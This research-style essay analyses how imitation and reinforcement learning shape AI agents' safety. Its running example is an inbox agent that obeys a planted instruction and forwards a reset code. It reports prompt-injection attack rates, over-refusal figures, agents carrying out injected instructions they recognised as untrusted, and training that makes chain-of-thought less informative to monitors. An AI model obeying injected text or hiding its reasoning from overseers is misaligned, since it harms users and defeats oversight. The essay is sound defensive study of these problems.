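If the inbox agent learns only from runs in which the planted instruction was ignored, none of its training examples show what to do after copying the attacker's address into a draft.

As a remedy, Bengio and colleagues replaced some of the correct previous words with the network's own, replacing more as training went on. A standard captioning score rose from 28.8 to 30.6. Training only on the network's own words cut the score to 11.2. Mixing in random words gave 29.2, so a little of the gain may come from noise in the input.

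Ranzato and colleagues found this remedy flawed because the target still comes from the reference text. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the network has written "I took a walk", training pushes it to write "walk" again. An agent has the same problem when it departs from a demonstration, because the demonstration's next step may no longer make sense. The agent needs a target that fits what it did.

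### Why errors can grow with the square of the run's length

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard analysis. An agent takes $T$ steps and departs from an expert's choice at an average rate of $\epsilon$ per step, measured on histories from the expert's runs. After its first mistake, the agent may be on an unfamiliar history, and in the worst case it gets every later step wrong too.

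A mistake therefore does the most damage at the first step. An average error rate of 0.01 over 50 steps allows a 50% chance of a mistake at step one and none at later steps in the demonstrated states. Half of the runs then go wrong for all 50 steps, which gives 25 expected mistakes. In general, the bound is $T^2\epsilon$.

The next table assumes a 1% chance of a new mistake at every step instead.

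| Steps in the run | Expected mistakes if the agent always recovers | If the first mistake ruins the rest | Bound $T^2\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 37.2 | 100 |

To avoid this growth, Ross and colleagues have the expert label the agent's own histories. Their algorithm, DAgger, first trains the agent on expert runs. The agent then acts, and the expert gives the action it would have taken at each point the agent reached. DAgger adds these answers to the dataset, retrains the agent on everything, and repeats the process for several rounds.

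The proof compares the agent with a series of hybrids. Let $\pi_{1:t}$ be the agent for the first $t$ steps and the expert from then on, and let $J$ be the expected total cost of a run. The gap between the agent $\pi$ and the expert $\pi^*$ is then

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[J(\pi_{1:t}) - J(\pi_{1:t-1})\right] \le u\,T\,\epsilon'$$

Each term in the sum is the number of mistakes added by letting the agent take one more step before the expert takes over. That step adds mistakes only if the agent departs from the expert, which it does at an average rate of $\epsilon'$ on its own histories. The constant $u$ is the most mistakes that one wrong step can add when the expert takes every step after it. With $u = 1$, $\epsilon' = 0.01$ and $T = 50$, the bound is 0.5 mistakes instead of 25.

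These two bounds use different error rates. An agent that errs on 1% of the expert's histories may err far more often on the histories it produces itself, and DAgger can only reduce this second rate to roughly what the best available model achieves on all the collected data.

The constant $u$ also matters for safety because it depends on how well an expert could recover from the agent's mistake. If the inbox agent opens the wrong email, an expert can open the right one at the next step, so $u$ is small. But if the agent forwards the reset code, nobody can take it back. When a single step can cause harm that lasts for the rest of the run, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic in $T$ again.

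*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar bound for RL on fixed conversation logs. For a conversation of $H$ turns, numbered from 0, the bound weights the agent's deviation at turn $i$ by $H-i$, so a deviation in the first of ten turns counts ten times as much as one in the last. Having the agent talk to a simulated user removes this mismatch but adds another of the same form, because simulators don't behave like real users. For example, they often accept wrong answers that a person would reject.

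### Language models that recover by themselves

These results are all upper bounds, so errors may compound less in practice. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, measured the effect in a language model trained on Wikipedia. They gave the model the opening of an article, followed by either real text or its own earlier output, and compared the quality of what it wrote next.

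When models continued real text instead of their own, the automatic scores improved by about 1% at most, and the gap did not grow meaningfully as the preceding text lengthened from 20 to 60 tokens. Human raters scored the continuations of real text about 1% higher for quality and 3% to 4% higher for consistency. Shuffling the words of the preceding text worsened one score by only 6% to 10%, and the effect faded as the model wrote more. He and colleagues conclude that language models can recover from their own errors.

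The result may not extend to agents, because a user's task often allows far fewer acceptable continuations than a Wikipedia article does. A wrong tool call can also delete a file and return output that leads the agent to make more mistakes, whereas a clumsy sentence changes nothing outside the text. The test is also limited, as He and colleagues acknowledge, because a model that ignored its context completely would pass despite producing poor text.

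### When imitation avoids the quadratic cost

A newer theoretical result weakens the case for labelling the learner's own histories. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses imitation with the log loss, the same loss that SFT uses. It considers the chance that a run departs from the expert at least once. For example, an agent that errs independently on 1% of steps departs from the expert in about 39% of 50-step runs.

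Up to the first departure, the agent and a deterministic expert have identical histories. The chance of a departure is therefore the same whether the agent or the expert is acting, and a low loss on the expert's runs limits it directly. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model could represent, and $R$ is the largest possible total reward. The length of the run does not appear. If the agent can earn reward at every step, $R$ grows with the length, so the shortfall grows linearly and not quadratically.

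This doesn't contradict Ross and colleagues, whose analysis takes the error rate as given. Their bound of 25 still applies to an agent that errs on 1% of the expert's steps. Foster and colleagues show how many demonstrations it takes to make departures rare. Under their assumptions, this number need not grow with the square of the run's length.

Agents meet only some of those assumptions. The model has to use the same parameters at every step, which language models do. The expert has to be deterministic, but teacher models usually sample their responses. For an expert that samples its actions and earns reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow quadratically in the worst case, though it grows more slowly if mistakes are recoverable. The model also has to be able to copy the expert exactly, which is doubtful when a small student imitates a much larger teacher.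 Foster and colleagues say this last condition may fail in practice.

A loss mask can also invalidate the argument, because the proof requires the loss to cover every expert action. Masking tool outputs is harmless here because the environment produces them, but a mask that skips some of the expert's decisions leaves the agent free to act differently from the expert at those points.

### What a loss mask can and cannot change

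A loss mask cannot remove exposure bias because it only selects which tokens the model learns to predict. The histories before those tokens come from the dataset, and no choice of loss weights can add histories that the dataset lacks.

This limits what developers can expect from training on masked errors. Suppose the inbox demonstrations were written by another model, whose typical error is to forward the reset code and then apologise. With the forwarding call masked, the student learns what to do after such a call. But if the student's own typical error is to quote the code in a draft reply, it has had no training on what to do after that error.

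### Letting an expert take over partway

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) first checked whether coding agents drift away from the expert they imitate. They ran two students and their expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 times on each of ten software problems and converted the histories into numerical summaries. The distance between student and expert dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising. The expert's own runs stayed close to one another. The students had clearly left the situations in their training data, though their histories weren't necessarily worse for being different.

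To cover those situations, the researchers let the student start a task and handed it to the expert at a random turn between 0 and 30. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug before the expert found and fixed it. The researchers kept only runs whose final code passed the tests, and masked all the student's turns. Unlike in DAgger, where the expert provides a single step at each point, the expert here finishes the task, so the tests can check its work.

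The table shows results for a 32-billion-parameter student on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues. The student had already trained on 2,000 expert demonstrations.

| Further training | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 expert demonstrations | 36.0% |
| 961 handed-over runs and 961 demonstrations | 39.0% |
| 961 handed-over runs and 2,000 demonstrations | 40.0% |
| Handed-over runs with loss on the student's turns too | 31.8% |
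| Handed-over runs without the filter for repetitive behaviour | 36.4% |

An agent trained on about 2,000 examples resolved 23 more issues when half of the demonstrations were replaced with handed-over runs. This is some of the best evidence that exposure bias hurts agents, because the expert is the same in both cases and the main difference is whether it continues its own history or the agent's.

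Without the mask, this student lost almost all of the gain, probably because a run can pass the tests despite many poor turns by the student, and training without the mask teaches the student to repeat them. Training on successful runs that the student had written entirely itself made the 32B model much worse, so familiar histories help only if the supervised steps are good. The mask made no difference for a 7-billion-parameter student, which resolved 17% of a smaller set of issues with or without it, up from 13.3%.

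None of these scores measures safety. The closest is a judge model's analysis of the failed patches, which attributed 24.2% of them to not following instructions when training used the mask and 47.0% when it didn't. Training on ordinary demonstrations gave a similar rate to training with the mask, at 22.8%.

Lauffer and colleagues note that their method lacks DAgger's guarantee. Once the expert takes over, the later histories come mostly from the expert, and the student's part becomes outdated as training changes the student.

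The expert can also struggle on a history it would never have produced. *SAGE-OPD* reduces the weight of a teacher's feedback where the teacher is unsure. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026), a method for reasoning models, has the teacher continue from the last sound step, then attaches that continuation to the student's flawed reasoning with a word such as "However". This suits reasoning, where the model can abandon a wrong step. After a tool call, a correction written for the earlier state may no longer fit. Ranzato and colleagues found the same flaw in fixed targets.

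*Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) also keeps the student's wrong action in the context. It trains the student to write both the expert's critique of that action and the corrected action, so that the student learns why the action was wrong.

### Recovering from real failures

When a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 agent fails a terminal task, *ReTerm* saves a snapshot of the virtual machine. A stronger model then has to finish the task from that snapshot, including any files and settings the agent broke. SFT applies the loss only to the stronger model's tokens.

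The agent's failures change as it improves, so a fixed dataset gradually stops matching them. The method therefore adds an RL stage that picks a recent failed run and starts 16 new attempts from its snapshot. Each update combines eight groups of ordinary attempts with two groups of recovery attempts.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the original agent solved 20.2% of tasks, and SFT on recoveries raised this to 25.8%. Ordinary GRPO reached 28.0%, and the version with recovery attempts reached 34.8%. The gap between the two GRPO versions is about six of the 89 tasks, and the results appear to come from a single pass through the benchmark, so some of the gap could be chance. The comparison also lacks a model trained on the same teacher's demonstrations from a clean start, so we can't tell how much of the SFT gain comes from starting in failed states.

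Recovery remained difficult. Apart from mistakes in using commands, the final agent recovered from at most 32% of errors of any type.

Like the scores of Lauffer and colleagues, these results measure capability. A limitation that matters more for safety is that the method's training prompt tells the agent that its previous attempt failed. An inbox agent that has just forwarded a reset code gets only a confirmation from the mail server, so it would have to notice the failure itself before it could use what it had learned about recovery.

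### Turning safety failures into training data

*On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, 2026) does measure safety. It presents a method called FATE. The agent attempts tasks from AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, and AgentHarm, a set of harmful requests for agents. Automatic checks find the runs where it obeyed an attacker, helped with a harmful request or refused a legitimate one. The same model then reads the task, its failed run and the feedback from the checks, and writes eight repaired runs.

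The software resets the environment, carries out each repair and scores it for security, usefulness, over-refusal and valid tool use. It discards repairs that fall below a minimum on any of the last three. It also discards a repair if another scores at least as well on every measure and clearly better on at least one. SFT then trains the model on the selected repairs, with the task, the failed run and the feedback masked from the loss. An RL stage follows.

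The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on tasks held out from training.

| Method | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Harmful requests carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 13.2% | 71.9% |
| SFT on the failed runs | 83.4% | 10.8% | 75.0% |
| Tool filter, no training | 55.2% | 31.2% | – |
| Unfiltered repairs | 62.1% | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| Repairs by a stronger model | 56.8% | 34.4% | 17.2% |
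| Repairs chosen only for security | 55.2% | 28.6% | 14.1% |
| FATE | 54.0% | 39.2% | 12.5% |

FATE made the agent safer and reduced unnecessary refusals from 10.4% to 8.2%, but attackers still succeeded in more than half of the runs. The paper's headline 33.5% reduction in attack success compares FATE with the untrained model, not the "strong baselines" mentioned in the abstract. Filtering the available tools came within about a percentage point of FATE on attack success, but the agent completed fewer tasks.

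The results don't show that exposure bias caused the original failures. Repairs by a stronger model worked nearly as well as the agent's own, so it mattered little who wrote the supervised text. Checking the repairs mattered more. Yin and colleagues also did not compare FATE with expert demonstrations of the same tasks, a comparison that a test of exposure bias needs.

FATE's repairs don't closely match the histories the agent sees in use either. Each repair restarts the task in a clean environment, so the agent learns to redo a task rather than recover partway through one. During training, the context also includes the agent's failed run and the checker's feedback. An agent in ordinary use has neither, so the benefit has to transfer through the shared parameters.

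The repair prompt asks for observations as well as actions, and the loss covers the whole accepted repair. Unless the software masks the observations, this training also teaches the agent to write tool outputs.

### When an attacker changes the history

Exposure bias is a weak explanation for the inbox agent's failure. The agent takes only two turns, so errors can compound very little. With an error rate of 0.01 per turn, the quadratic bound is 0.04 mistakes and the linear bound is 0.02. The unfamiliar part of the history is the planted instruction, which the agent would encounter even if its earlier steps were perfect.

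Labelling the agent's own histories helps here only if they contain realistic attacks. SecOPD trains on the student's own responses to attacked text, but its training data has no tools. Kong and colleagues' household agents have the same limit, since they trained on their own histories but those histories included no customers.

Compounding errors are a more plausible cause of safety failures in runs of dozens of turns, where an agent may gradually lose track of what the user authorised. A test would need two datasets with the same tasks, attacks, expert and number of supervised tokens. The expert would continue from its own history in the first dataset and from the student's history in the second, and the loss would apply only to the expert's steps in both. If exposure bias is an important cause, training on the second dataset should lower attack success more, and the difference should grow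 with run length.

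## Does the reward reach the tokens that decide safety?

Reinforcement learning largely avoids exposure bias because the agent trains on its own runs. But a run usually gets a single score at the end, and the training method has to divide the credit or blame among hundreds of tokens, which is called the credit assignment problem. Common methods simply give every token the agent wrote the same advantage, so the tokens that forwarded the reset code get no more blame than the tokens that fetched the inbox.

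### One advantage for the whole run

GRPO samples $G$ runs of the same task and gives every token in run $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where $R_i$ is the run's score. Suppose the inbox agent forwards the code in two of eight runs. The six safe runs score 1 and the two unsafe runs score 0, so every token in a safe run has an advantage of +0.58 and every token in an unsafe run has −1.73.

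The forwarding call still carries only 7.5% of the weight in an unsafe run, so most of the blame falls on other tokens.

This is less harmful than it looks, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. If all eight runs begin with the same 145 tokens, the six positive advantages and the two negative ones cancel on those tokens. In practice the agent words its reasoning differently each time, so a harmless phrase becomes less likely only because it appeared in an unsafe run. These errors tend to average out over many groups, but they add noise that can make the decision's signal hard to detect.

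*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) points out that a shared reward can also misplace credit when a run succeeds, because it reinforces any unnecessary tool calls in that run. If the inbox agent opened a private folder it didn't need and then ignored the attacker, training would reinforce both actions.

Groups in which every run gets the same score can also be common, and they give GRPO no learning signal. With eight runs per group, an agent that forwards the code 2% of the time produces only safe runs in 85% of groups, and one that forwards it 98% of the time produces only unsafe runs just as often. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) deals with uniformly unsafe groups by adding explicit safe examples to train on.

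Removing all negative feedback doesn't solve the problem. When Kong and colleagues tried it, their student model often called tools that didn't exist. A KL penalty in the reward varies from token to token, but it measures drift from the reference model, not how much each token contributed to harm.

### How averaging changes the weights

Runs of different lengths complicate this further. Suppose each unsafe run continues for eight more harmless turns of 100 tokens after forwarding the code. An unsafe run then has 1,200 generated tokens in 11 turns, while a safe run has 400 tokens in two turns. The table shows each part's share of the group's total weight, before multiplying by the advantages.

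| What counts equally | Two unsafe runs | Their forwarding calls | Refusals in the six safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | 50% | 1.3% | 3.8% |
| Every turn | 65% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Every run | 25% | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| Every run, and every turn within a run | 25% | 0.4% | 4.4% |

Weighting every run equally stops long failures from dominating the update, but it also leaves less weight on the forwarding calls. The updates to the opening that the runs share no longer cancel out, because an opening token now weighs three times as much in a short safe run as in a long unsafe one. Training therefore reinforces that opening. All four methods put less than 2% of the weight on the calls that did the harm.

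According to *When Credit Turns Against Tools*, this kind of imbalance can make agents worse at using tools. Failed runs may contain more tool-call tokens per turn than successful ones, and token averaging gives long failures extra weight. Agents also tend to retry after an error, so training penalizes their attempts to recover as well. The proposed remedy, TACA, raises the advantages of all the tool-call tokens in a group by the same amount, just enough to bring their mean up to zero.

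That could weaken safety training. In the original group of eight inbox runs, with 400 tokens each, the mean advantage over tool-call tokens is −0.40. Raising this mean to zero protects legitimate calls, but it also changes the advantage of the harmful forwarding call from −1.73 to −1.33, which reduces its penalty by almost a quarter.

### Giving action tokens more weight

A more direct approach is to put more weight on the tokens that specify actions. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in four simulated environments, actions made up 2.6% to 15.3% of the tokens the models wrote, and reasoning made up the rest.

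They then looked for the tokens most closely related to the outcome. They used a frozen model's raw scores to compute an "energy" for each token, which they treat as a measure of uncertainty. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the average energy of the action tokens had a correlation of 0.54 with how much the reward varied between runs of the same puzzle. The correlation for reasoning tokens was about zero. This suggests that action tokens are more closely related to the outcome, but it doesn't show that reasoning has no effect on it. Energy is also an imperfect measure of uncertainty, because adding the same number to every raw score changes the energy without changing any probability.

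Their method, ActFocus, multiplies the loss on reasoning tokens by 0.1 and the loss on action tokens by 1 to 1.5, with the highest weights on high-energy tokens. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the overall loss the same size. They tested it with GRPO and with PPO, an older method in which a second model, the critic, predicts the final reward at each token, so different tokens can get different advantages. The table shows success rates with equal weights and then with ActFocus.

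| Environment and model size | PPO, end of training | GRPO, best point in training | GRPO, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 3B | 26.2% → 37.5% | 17.8% → 23.2% | 0.0% → 23.2% |
| FrozenLake (slippery grid), 3B | 16.6% → 27.0% | 26.2% → 19.1% | 12.5% → 6.8% |
| Sudoku, 1.5B | 81.2% → 95.7% | 70.9% → 80.9% | 15.8% → 79.5% |
| WebShop (online shopping), 3B | 22.7% → 36.7% | 44.9% → 51.6% | 14.1% → 51.6% |

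Much of the improvement under GRPO comes from avoiding a collapse late in training. At the best point in training, performance improves by 5 to 10 points in three environments and gets worse in FrozenLake. Moves in FrozenLake sometimes go in a random direction, so extra weight on the actions may have made training more sensitive to luck.

On WebShop, removing the loss from reasoning altogether eventually made training collapse, and the best weight for the reasoning loss was 0.3. He and colleagues suggest that shopping requires the model to keep improving its reasoning, for instance when it compares products. The inbox agent probably needs this too, because it has to work out where an instruction came from.

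For the inbox agent, these weights would raise the forwarding call's share from 7.5% to about 36%. But if only tool calls count as actions, the share of a refusal written as text would fall from 7.5% to about 4%. Training would then strongly penalize the harmful call but barely reinforce the refusal.

### Splitting credit by action and then by token

ActFocus changes the weights but leaves the advantages alone, so under GRPO a harmless call in a failed run still gets the full blame. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Much, Then Where*, present FACTOR, which first decides how much credit each action deserves. Let $V(x_t)$ be the expected final score given the history $x_t$ before action $t$, and let $r_t$ be any reward received right after that action. The action's credit is

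$$A_t = r_t + V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t)$$

In the inbox example, the expected score is 0.75 at the start and still about 0.75 after the agent fetches the emails, so fetching gets a credit of about 0. Forwarding the code lowers the expected score to 0, so that call gets a credit of about −0.75. The credits always add up to the advantage of the whole run.

FACTOR estimates $V$ by returning to two saved points in a run and playing four short continuations from each. This takes 3.5 times as many environment interactions as SERL, the method it builds on, and 25% more time. It also requires an environment that can return to a saved state, which is easier with a simulated mail server than a real one.

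The second step divides each action's credit among its tokens. A frozen copy of the model rescores the tokens after reading the action's result. The resulting weights are never negative and average 1 within an action, so they can't change the action's average credit or make negative credit positive. The loss averages over the tokens in each action, then across actions.

The next table shows success rates for a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs. ScienceWorld is a set of simulated science tasks.

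| Method | Household tasks | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75.4% | 64.3% | 35.5% |
| SERL | 89.8% | 80.0% | 44.7% |
| FACTOR | 92.0% | 82.4% | 48.9% |
| Without the split by action | 89.9% | 80.5% | 45.4% |
| Without the split by token | 92.2% | 80.8% | 46.8% |
| Action credits shuffled | 90.8% | 82.5% | 44.9% |
| Every token counted equally in the loss | 90.3% | 80.4% | 45.1% |

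Removing the split by action lowers performance by 2.5 points on average, compared with 1.2 for removing the split by token. Counting every token equally also lowers it by 2.5 points, so the simple choice of how to average matters as much as the more elaborate credit estimate.

Shuffling the credits made no difference on WebShop, which casts some doubt on whether crediting the right action explains the gain there. The sign of the credit estimates matched a more careful estimate only 84% of the time, so roughly one action in six was rewarded when it should have been penalized, or the reverse. FACTOR also splits credit only among actions, so the reasoning tokens still share the advantage of the whole run.

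Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, estimate credit for turns and tokens together, using one critic with two outputs. Each token's advantage is

$$A_{k,j} = A^{\text{turn}}_k + \alpha\left(A^{\text{tok}}_{k,j} - \overline{A^{\text{tok}}_k}\right)$$

for token $j$ of turn $k$, where the bar means the average over that turn. Subtracting the average leaves the turn's overall credit unchanged. Suppose the turn in which the inbox agent forwards the code has an advantage of −0.75, and the critic gives −0.2 to each of its 150 reasoning tokens and −1.0 to each of the 30 tokens of the call. With $\alpha = 1$, the reasoning tokens end up at −0.62 and the call at −1.42. A large enough $\alpha$ would make the reasoning tokens positive, which FACTOR's rule doesn't allow.

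On WebShop, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 72.8% success with this formula and 55.0% when the two advantages were simply added. Turn credit alone reached 59.8% with the same critic but 68.0% with a critic trained only for turns, so the benefit of adding token credit may be smaller than the same-critic comparison suggests. VETTA's lead over other methods shrinks with a larger model. At 7 billion parameters, VETTA scored 95.5% on household tasks and 76.0% on WebShop, compared with 94.3% and 75.2% for the best alternatives.

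All three studies measure task success, not safety. Assigning credit to each action could work well for irreversible harm, because the expected score drops to zero at the call that does the damage. This works only if the reward detects the damage.

### Safety labels for whole runs

Safety training often judges the run as a whole. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, train agents that operate a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard. They plant hazards such as phishing pages and deceptive pop-ups in ordinary tasks, and software checks for a forbidden event after every action. One such event makes the entire run unsafe, even if the agent later undoes its effects:

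$$r = r_{\text{task}} \times \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[\text{no hazard triggered at step } t]$$

Here $r_{\text{task}}$ is the score for the user's task, and the product is 1 for a safe run and 0 otherwise. The rule correctly gives 0 to an agent that enters a password on a fake site and then finishes the job. As an RL reward, though, it would penalize all 30 steps of a run equally for a hazard at step 12. It would also give 0 both to an agent that gives up at once and to one that finishes the task unsafely, so it would not favor the harmless failure.

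Kang and colleagues avoid these problems by using the label only to select demonstrations for SFT. They exclude each unsafe run entirely, which wastes its good steps but doesn't penalize them. Their later RL stage uses only ordinary tasks and rewards only completion.

The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer tasks. OS-BLIND tests whether an agent avoids doing harm in risky situations. Its score also counts refusals and accidental failures as avoided harm.

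| Training | OSWorld tasks completed | OS-BLIND harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary tasks | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and safely handled hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and a larger share of refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| All three kinds, then RL | 54.2% | 64.3% |

Most of the improvement in safety came from 81 refusals among the 2,740 demonstrations. The 460 runs that passed the whole-run safety check helped much less on OS-BLIND, but replacing them with more refusals lowered the score on ordinary tasks by 6.5 points. Training the agent on the decision to stop seems to have mattered more for safety than training it on long runs in which nothing went wrong.

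RL on ordinary tasks barely reduced safety, even without a KL penalty. The two-point drop amounts to six of the 300 tests, so it could be due to chance. The RL stage was also short, with at most 100 updates at a low learning rate.

### Moving the safety reward closer to the decision

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) gives a more direct sign that rewarding the whole run can miss the decision that determines safety. In some of the attacks that still succeeded after RL training, the agent recognised the planted instruction as untrusted but carried it out anyway. The reward was based on the completed run and did not measure whether each action followed from the reasoning before it. In other runs, the agent treated legitimate details from outside sources as unsafe and failed the user's task. The paper suggests rewarding individual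 steps but leaves that to future work.

*CoDeL* (2026) narrows the comparison without a critic. It replays a recorded run up to the point where the agent has read the planted instruction, then samples several responses from there. The responses share all the tokens before that point, so those tokens get neither credit nor blame. For the inbox agent, a response with 150 tokens of reasoning and a 30-token decision would put 17% of the weight on the decision instead of 7.5%. The reward also includes the user's task, so the agent can't get the best score by abandoning it.

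*COMPASS* (2026) uses the same idea in preference training for search agents. It finds the step where a run becomes unsafe and trains the model to prefer a safe response over the unsafe one from that point.

A reward can also become more detailed without reaching particular tokens. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives each complete run separate scores for safe tool choice, safe arguments, safe responses and helpfulness. These scores can distinguish a wrong tool from a wrong argument, such as an incorrect address, but they don't show which step was responsible.

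### An explicit check before acting

Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, change both the structure of the run and the reward. In their method, MOSAIC, the agent writes a plan and then an optional safety check. It then calls a tool, gives a final answer or refuses by calling a special tool that ends the run. Refusal is therefore an action, as in Dai and colleagues' method.

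For each task, the agent produces four runs, and a judge model compares every pair. A run earns 1 point for each comparison it wins and half a point for each tie, so its score is between 0 and 3. Smaller terms reward correct formatting and penalise long turns. Comparing runs helps most clearly when all four are acceptable, because it can still rank them, while a judge that only labelled each run acceptable or not would give them equal scores.

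MOSAIC still relies on GRPO, which gives every token in a run the same advantage. If all four runs forward the reset code, the judge may rank one higher for adding a warning, but the updates to the forwarding call roughly cancel across the runs. Training would then make the warning more likely and leave the call about as likely as before.

The next table shows the effect of training. The harmful tasks and their harmless counterparts come from AgentHarm, and the last two columns come from another benchmark, Agent Security Bench.

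| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Success of attacks in tool outputs | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 40% → 33% | 90% → 84% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 46% → 43% | 44% → 85% |
| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 28% → 39% | 78% → 91% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 98% → 98% | 34% → 39% | 30% → 18% | 84% → 79% |

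The training affected the models differently. Phi-4, which had refused too much, became more useful but easier to attack. Qwen3-4B completed almost twice as many harmless tasks but also refused more of the harmless tasks in AgentHarm.

Small differences in the table may be noise. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the Qwen2.5 training six times, and the refusal rate on harmful tasks ranged from 75% to 94%. The resulting models completed 92% of harmless tasks on average, so the drop to 84% in the table is probably due to chance.

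The separate safety check had mixed effects. Qwen2.5 trained with the refusal tool but without the check refused only 59% of harmful tasks, fewer than in any of the repeated runs. But attacks in tool outputs succeeded in 24% of attacked runs, compared with 33% with the check. The agent also refused in only 28% of attacked runs, compared with 61% with the check. So in about half of them it neither obeyed the attacker nor stopped, which is closer to what an inbox agent should do. This version was trained only once. Qwen3-4B used the check on just 0.1% of turns after training, so the check can't explain much of that model's improvement.

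### Rewards on outputs also change the reasoning

MOSAIC's judge reads the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, so the agent can earn a better score by writing reasoning that looks careful. Agarwal and colleagues caution that the check doesn't guarantee that the next action follows from it.

A developer who wants reasoning to remain a useful record of how the agent decides might compute the reward from the outputs alone. But *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2025) shows that training of this kind can still make the reasoning less informative. If $z$ is the reasoning, $o$ the output and $x$ the prompt, the gradient of the expected reward is

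$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(o)\left(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x) + \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid x,z)\right)\right]$$

The reward $R(o)$ depends only on the output, but it also multiplies the reasoning's gradient. Reasoning that tends to lead to high-reward outputs therefore becomes more likely, whether or not it reveals what the agent is doing. The second term affects the reasoning too, because the same parameters produce both the reasoning and the output. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may also start to write safe-looking reasoning.

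Masking the reasoning from the RL loss removes only the first term. It can also do harm, as the collapse on WebShop showed. Drori and colleagues tested two countermeasures that made the reasoning easier to monitor and improved task performance compared with ordinary training.

Keeping the reward away from the reasoning also depends on the training software working as intended. Anthropic has repeatedly graded reasoning by accident, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.
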